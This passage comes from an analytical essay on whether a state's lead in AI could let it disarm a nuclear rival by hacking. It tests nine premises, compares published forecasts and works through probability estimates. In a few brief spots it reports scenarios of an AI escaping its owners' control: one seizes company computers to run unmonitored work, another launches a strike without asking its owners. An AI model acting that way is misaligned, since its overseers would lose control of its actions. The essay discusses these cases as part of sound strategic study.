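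Without the attacker's physical weapons, the rival's weapons in either account would remain intact, and the rival could use them as soon as it restored one route for launch orders. These arguments therefore give little support to the claim that a cyberattack alone could disarm a nuclear power, but they do support the claim that hacking could make a nuclear first strike more likely to succeed.

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a large enough AI lead to build what the attack requires. He puts the current American lead over China at seven months. If the lead stayed that long and the preparations took two years, China would match the attacker's starting AI after seven months and could use it to protect its forces for the remaining 17. Pimpale expects the leader to stay ahead by improving its weapons faster than the rival can respond. But thousands of new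 satellites and interceptors would be hard to hide, and a rival that saw them could put its forces on higher alert, ending the peacetime conditions the plan depends on.

A faster version would use weapons the attacker already has. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy noted that rivals might not notice if the United States began using AI to analyse intelligence it already collects. If that analysis revealed where the hidden weapons were, an attacker could strike within months and use a cyberattack to slow the response. China looks like the more vulnerable target because it keeps so many warheads in storage. Kristensen and Korda report that, according to American officials, China keeps one missile submarine on near-continuous patrol, possibly with nuclear warheads. The attacker would still have to find that submarine and start a nuclear war, and if the analysis was wrong, only today's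 missile defences would protect the attacker.

### Would fear of a strike make states launch sooner?

A state that expects to lose its launch network may decide to use it while it can. Pimpale reports that fear of an American first strike was allegedly part of why China moved towards launching on warning. A Chinese military document allows China to launch after confirming an attack but before the warheads land. Russia's 2024 policy permits nuclear use on reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing its border. Pimpale suspects that in practice states would probably wait for at least one detonation before launching.

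Launching sooner is a particularly poor answer to hacking, because it depends on computers the hacker may have entered. Warning systems have produced convincing false alarms even without an attacker. In 1980 the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about a minute from calling President Carter about hundreds of incoming missiles when he learned that the alarm was false. Accounts differ over whether a training tape or a failed computer chip caused it. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from a cloud for a missile launch.

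An alarm may be weak evidence of an attack. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and a serious false alarm happens once a decade. If every real attack also sets off an alarm, only about 1 per cent of alarms are real. A government that comes to think an attack is twice as likely should still expect only about 2 per cent to be real. A crisis could raise that figure much further, and an intruder in the warning network could make false alarms more common at the same time.

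Governments could also give launch authority to more commanders, so that an attack on one leader or headquarters would not stop a response. Goldstein and Salib describe a more extreme measure, a system that launches automatically unless it receives a coded signal at regular intervals. Cutting its communications would trigger the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent. The system might strongly deter an attacker who knew about it, but an ordinary power failure or a cut cable could start a nuclear war.

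A state that keeps more submarines at sea, buries extra cables or maintains a few communication channels that use no software has less need to launch early, so it can wait and check whether an attack is real. These precautions don't require AI as good as the attacker's, but a government would have to take them before the crisis began.

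## Which premises carry the conclusion, and which are only stated?

A premise carries the conclusion if the conclusion no longer follows without it. We can test each of the nine premises by assuming that it is false and the other eight are true, then asking whether the state in the lead could still disarm its rival and might still choose to. The answer depends on what the rival would retaliate with.

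### Removing one premise at a time

| Premise removed | Cyber retaliation | Conventional forces | Nuclear retaliation | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up its own development | Stands | Stands | Stands | A longer lead |
| A short lead brings a large capability gap | Stands | Stands | Stands | A longer lead, or attacks that beat defence even between equals |
| Offence dominance | Stands | Stands | Stands | A very large capability gap |
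| Shared software | Stands | Stands | Stands | A separate flaw for each system |
| Secret preparation | Weakened | Stands if the gap is very large | Fails | None in the nuclear case |
| The attacker can reach the systems that retaliation needs | Fails | Fails | Fails | Physical weapons |
| Effects start together and last | Fails | Stands if troops follow quickly | Fails | Troops or missiles that exploit a short outage |
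| The attacker knows the strike will work and its AI will obey | Weakened | Weakened | Fails | None |
| Leaders accept the remaining risk | Fails | Fails | Fails | None |

The conclusion still follows without any one of the first four premises, even in the nuclear case, although two of them, acceleration and the lead, get most of the attention. The later premises already assume that the attacker has implants in every system that carries launch orders, and that those systems will all fail together for long enough. Given that, it doesn't matter whether the attacker got in through one shared flaw or a hundred separate ones. The first four premises are reasons to believe that an attacker could get that far, and someone who rejected all four would have little reason left to believe it.

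The nuclear conclusion depends on all five of the other premises. Secrecy is necessary even if every network is open to attack, because a rival that sees the strike coming can launch its missiles while its communication links still work. If the attacker can't know beforehand that the strike will work, it might still succeed by luck, but few leaders would risk their cities on that chance.

An attack on conventional forces needs fewer of the premises, because even partial success helps the attacker. But leaders who order a conventional or cyber strike on a nuclear-armed rival must still accept some risk of nuclear retaliation.

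### Premises that can replace one another

Replacing one premise usually makes another harder to satisfy. A long lead can replace rapid self-improvement, but at the rates of progress measured in 2025 and 2026, a fifty-fold gap in hacking ability would require a lead of 16 months to nearly four years. The rival would have that time to notice, steal the AI or protect its forces. The attacker can also exploit separate flaws in each system instead of relying on shared software, but then its AI has to succeed against each system almost every time.

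The capability gap and offence dominance can partly substitute for each other, but they lead to different results. A state with far better AI may win even if defence has the advantage between equals. If attack easily beats defence between equals, a state may not need a lead, but its rival could disarm it just as easily. Both states would then fear striking second, and neither would dominate the other.

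Physical weapons can replace some of the hacking. In his June 2026 article, Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at once: suppress launch on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, stop the surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He thinks cost has been the main obstacle. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as its rival and can't keep up. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the defender can afford more interceptors than its rival can afford missiles. This argument doesn't require AI to improve itself rapidly or military systems to share software. But it would take until about the mid-2030s, and the result would be a nuclear attack supported by some hacking.

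### What the texts argue for

The next table covers five of the best-known texts. "Argued" means the author gives a reason or evidence for the premise, "stated" means the author only asserts it, and "implied" means the claim makes little sense without it. The marks apply to the passages where each author discusses military advantage. The column for *AI 2027* covers the story's early 2027 episodes and Dean's security supplement.

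| Premise | Situational Awareness | Mitre | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI 2027 and Dean | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Argued, in an earlier chapter | Absent | Absent here; discussed under loss of control | Argued: automated programmers make algorithmic progress four times faster | Absent: cheaper engineering is enough |
| Capability gap | Argued for years, from the Gulf War; stated for months | Implied: "first-mover advantage" | Stated: like "the Conquistadors" against the Aztecs | Argued: forecasts of hacking ability | Argued: far cheaper military hardware |
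| Offence dominance | Implied: hacking "could shut down" militaries | Implied: AI "so proficient" at exploiting flaws | Implied: a weapon that destroys infrastructure "comprehensively" | Stated: AI attacks "faster than defenders can respond" | Argued, but about missiles and interceptors |
| Shared software | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Secrecy | Absent for hacking; stated for drones | Implied: "sudden emergence" | Stated: "strategic surprise" | Stated: early attacks are covert, to keep "a lasting bug in place" | Absent: considers a rival that notices |
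| Reach | Implied: "remotely deactivating all the nukes" | Stated, for cyber retaliation only | Stated for infrastructure; nuclear deterrence survives | Absent for weapons; air gaps protect an AI project | Absent: doubts that warning systems could be "hacked outright" |
| Timing | Absent | Implied: "completely disables" | Stated: "suddenly and comprehensively" | Absent | Stated: all six requirements "simultaneously" |
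| Foreknowledge and obedient AI | Absent: controlling the AI is a "novel" challenge | Absent: AGI might act "beyond human control" | Absent: a state might lose control of its AI | Absent: the AI might take over its own servers | Absent |
| Acceptance of risk | Implied: victory without "significant casualties" | Absent | Absent | Implied, for sabotage: the President approves it | Argued: fewer deaths make a nuclear strike more acceptable |

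The authors argue mostly for acceleration and the capability gap. None of the five authors argues for shared software, secrecy, reach, timing or foreknowledge. Only Pimpale argues about acceptance of risk, and that argument concerns more accurate nuclear weapons. In the nuclear case, then, the authors give almost no argument for the five premises the conclusion needs.

This gap isn't always a fault, since Mitre and Hendrycks and colleagues never made the strong claim. It becomes a weakness when someone cites their texts to support that claim.

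Dean works out the capability gap in the most detail, but even he doesn't show that it would let one state disarm another. In his figures for August 2027, the American AI's hacking horizon is four times the Chinese one, and American sabotage slows Chinese AI research by 10 per cent. By December the gap has grown more than twelvefold but the slowdown only fourfold, partly because the Chinese site has become much better protected. If nuclear forces also improved their protection as the danger grew, a large capability gap might help an attacker much less than its size suggests.

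Lalwani and Winter-Levy discuss reach, timing and foreknowledge at the greatest length, in their interview with 80,000 Hours, and treat them mostly as reasons to doubt the conclusion. Their caution could partly reflect their field, since specialists in deterrence may find backup radios easier to imagine than superintelligence. But nobody on the other side has answered them at similar length.

### Nine premises at 90 per cent

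If nine independent premises are each 90 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is 39 per cent, and it falls to 13 per cent if each is 80 per cent likely. So a reader can consistently find every premise likely and the whole argument unlikely. But neither figure is a good estimate of the chance of a disarming strike.

The premises aren't independent. An AI that was far ahead would make several of them more likely at once, since it could find more flaws, hide its implants better and simulate the strike more accurately. Suppose there is an 85 per cent chance that the AI is that good. If it is, each premise is 99 per cent likely, and if it isn't, each is 39 per cent likely. Each premise still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all nine are true is about 78 per cent.

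Some connections between the premises make the attacker's success less likely. Dean expects the American AI to have its fifty-fold advantage in December 2027. He gives it an 80 per cent chance of being able, at that point, to take over some of its own company's computers and run unmonitored work on them, and a 50 per cent chance of being able to seize a whole cluster. An AI good enough to break into a rival's networks could also be good enough to escape its owners, so if the premise about the capability gap is true, the premise about obedience is less likely to be true. If nine premises are each 90 per cent likely and we don't know how they are connected, the chance that they are all true could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

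An attacker may also have several routes to satisfying the first seven premises. If each premise independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding, one route has a 48 per cent chance of working, and at least one of three independent routes works 86 per cent of the time. The attacker must also know that the strike will work and accept the risk. If each of those has a 90 per cent chance, the overall probability is about 69 per cent. More routes could never raise it above 81 per cent, because every route depends on those last two premises.

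Long lists also push estimates down, because people are reluctant to give any item a probability very close to 100 per cent. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive military advantage, Pimpale has six requirements for a nuclear first strike, and the argument here has nine premises. If every item is given 90 per cent, the combined probabilities are 81, 53 and 39 per cent. The three arguments aren't identical, but much of the difference between these totals comes from how finely their authors divided them. A sceptic could split the premise about timing in two and lower the total again without finding a new objection. A list that is too short pushes the estimate up, because it leaves out whatever the author forgot.

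Multiplying the premises' probabilities is still a useful warning against treating a plausible story as a probable one. An estimate would be better if it focused mostly on the few premises that have no replacement.

### Means that nobody can foresee

Supporters of the strong version can reply that a superintelligence would get past any listed obstacle by methods people can't imagine. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects "completely new paradigms we can't yet begin to imagine", and Hendrycks and colleagues include "unknown unknowns" among possible superweapons.

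The reply is worth taking seriously because experts have been badly wrong about what is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read his remarks and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. If the best physicists alive had listed the obstacles to an atomic bomb that week, their list might have looked conclusive. If a superintelligence is at least as far ahead of us as Szilard was of Rutherford, our failure to see a way around deep bunkers and backup radios is weak evidence that there isn't one.

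It is hard to say what could count against this, because even if one method is shown to fail, the AI might find another. Physical limits are one possible check. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that even very powerful AI won't escape the laws of physics. He also mentioned an argument by Edward Geist of RAND that some of the problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though he wasn't sure he would go that far.

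Experiments could also help test the reply. Before giving an AI a well-defended test network, experts could list every way they think it might get in, and close as many as they can. If better AIs increasingly got in by ways nobody had listed, that would support the reply. If they kept failing once the listed ways were closed, that would count against it, at least for AIs of that level.

A more basic problem with the reply is that unforeseeable inventions could help either side. Aschenbrenner expects new defences as well as new weapons of mass destruction, and thinks they would "rapidly and repeatedly upend" deterrence. There is also no reason to expect the unforeseen method to be a cyberattack. A device that deactivated every warhead from a distance might not involve software, and its invention wouldn't make the premises about flaws and implants true.

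The atomic bomb precedent also can't support a forecast of months. Twelve years passed between Szilard's idea and the first bomb, but the organised American project took only about three of them. If research went ten times faster, roughly as Aschenbrenner expects, twelve years would become 14 months and three years would become less than four months. The precedent therefore fits either a short delay or a fairly long one, and nobody can say how long an unspecified invention would take to build. Aschenbrenner is most confident about the longer period. He finds it "clear" that armed forces without superintelligence would be outclassed "within a matter of years".

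Leaders would still have to trust the invention. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would believe it. A method that no human understood would probably be even harder to trust. Winter-Levy expects testing and changes to military doctrine to lag behind the technology, even if it arrives overnight. An AI that struck without asking its owners would avoid this delay, but they would no longer control the strike, or perhaps anything else.

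The possibility of unforeseen methods is a good reason not to call a disarming strike impossible. It supports the claim that something might defeat nuclear deterrence someday, which is much vaguer than the claim that hacking will do it within months.

### Conclusions that need fewer premises

Severe disruption is much easier to achieve than disarmament. An attacker that disables 60 of a rival's 100 power stations has caused a disaster, and it doesn't matter much which 60 fail or whether they all fail in the same hour. The attacker needs some advantage, from better AI or from the general ease of attack, and enough secrecy to get in. It doesn't need to reach the nuclear forces or predict the exact effects. But the victim can still retaliate, so the attacker's leaders must be willing to take that risk.

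Coercion below the nuclear level also requires that the victim would rather give in than escalate. This is plausible in a minor dispute, but coercion has a poor record on matters that a nuclear-armed state cares about deeply. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, but little ability to make it do what they want. He calls the record of using sanctions, information campaigns and cyber operations against nuclear-armed states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". Technological superiority didn't bring the United States victory in Vietnam or over the Taliban, even though neither opponent had nuclear weapons.

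A state with far better AI might have ways to pressure a rival that none of those cases involved, and it might prefer a bargain to a strike even if its lead were overwhelming. In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario, the American and Chinese AIs are both superintelligent, but the American one is more capable. The two make a deal that gives the Chinese AI some resources in deep space.

The conclusion that belief that a disarming strike is possible could itself cause a war needs the fewest premises. None of the nine premises has to be true, as long as enough leaders think they might be. Mitre told the Senate that perceptions of AGI's feasibility and of its first-mover advantage "could become as critical as the technology itself". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the mere impression that an adversary can locate a state's nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence.

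This belief could lead to the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. Katzke and Futerman point out that a saboteur anxious to avoid nuclear war might still expect that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories wouldn't start one. They think the leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant, didn't know about the project, or believed they could still win the race.

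A state that fears a disarming strike might also make its own nuclear forces more dangerous. Horowitz (2026) argues that states with less confidence in their second-strike capability are more likely to build AI into their nuclear forces in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Winter-Levy points to simpler risks, such as more accidents among mobile launchers that drive faster to avoid being found.

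Public claims about AI can add to the fear. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has written of using AI to secure an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's dominance at the end of the Cold War, which gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry. Lalwani advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a race for a wonder weapon, because this could worsen nuclear competition.

History only partly supports this conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the new weapon and the fear of it were real, but the United States did not attack.
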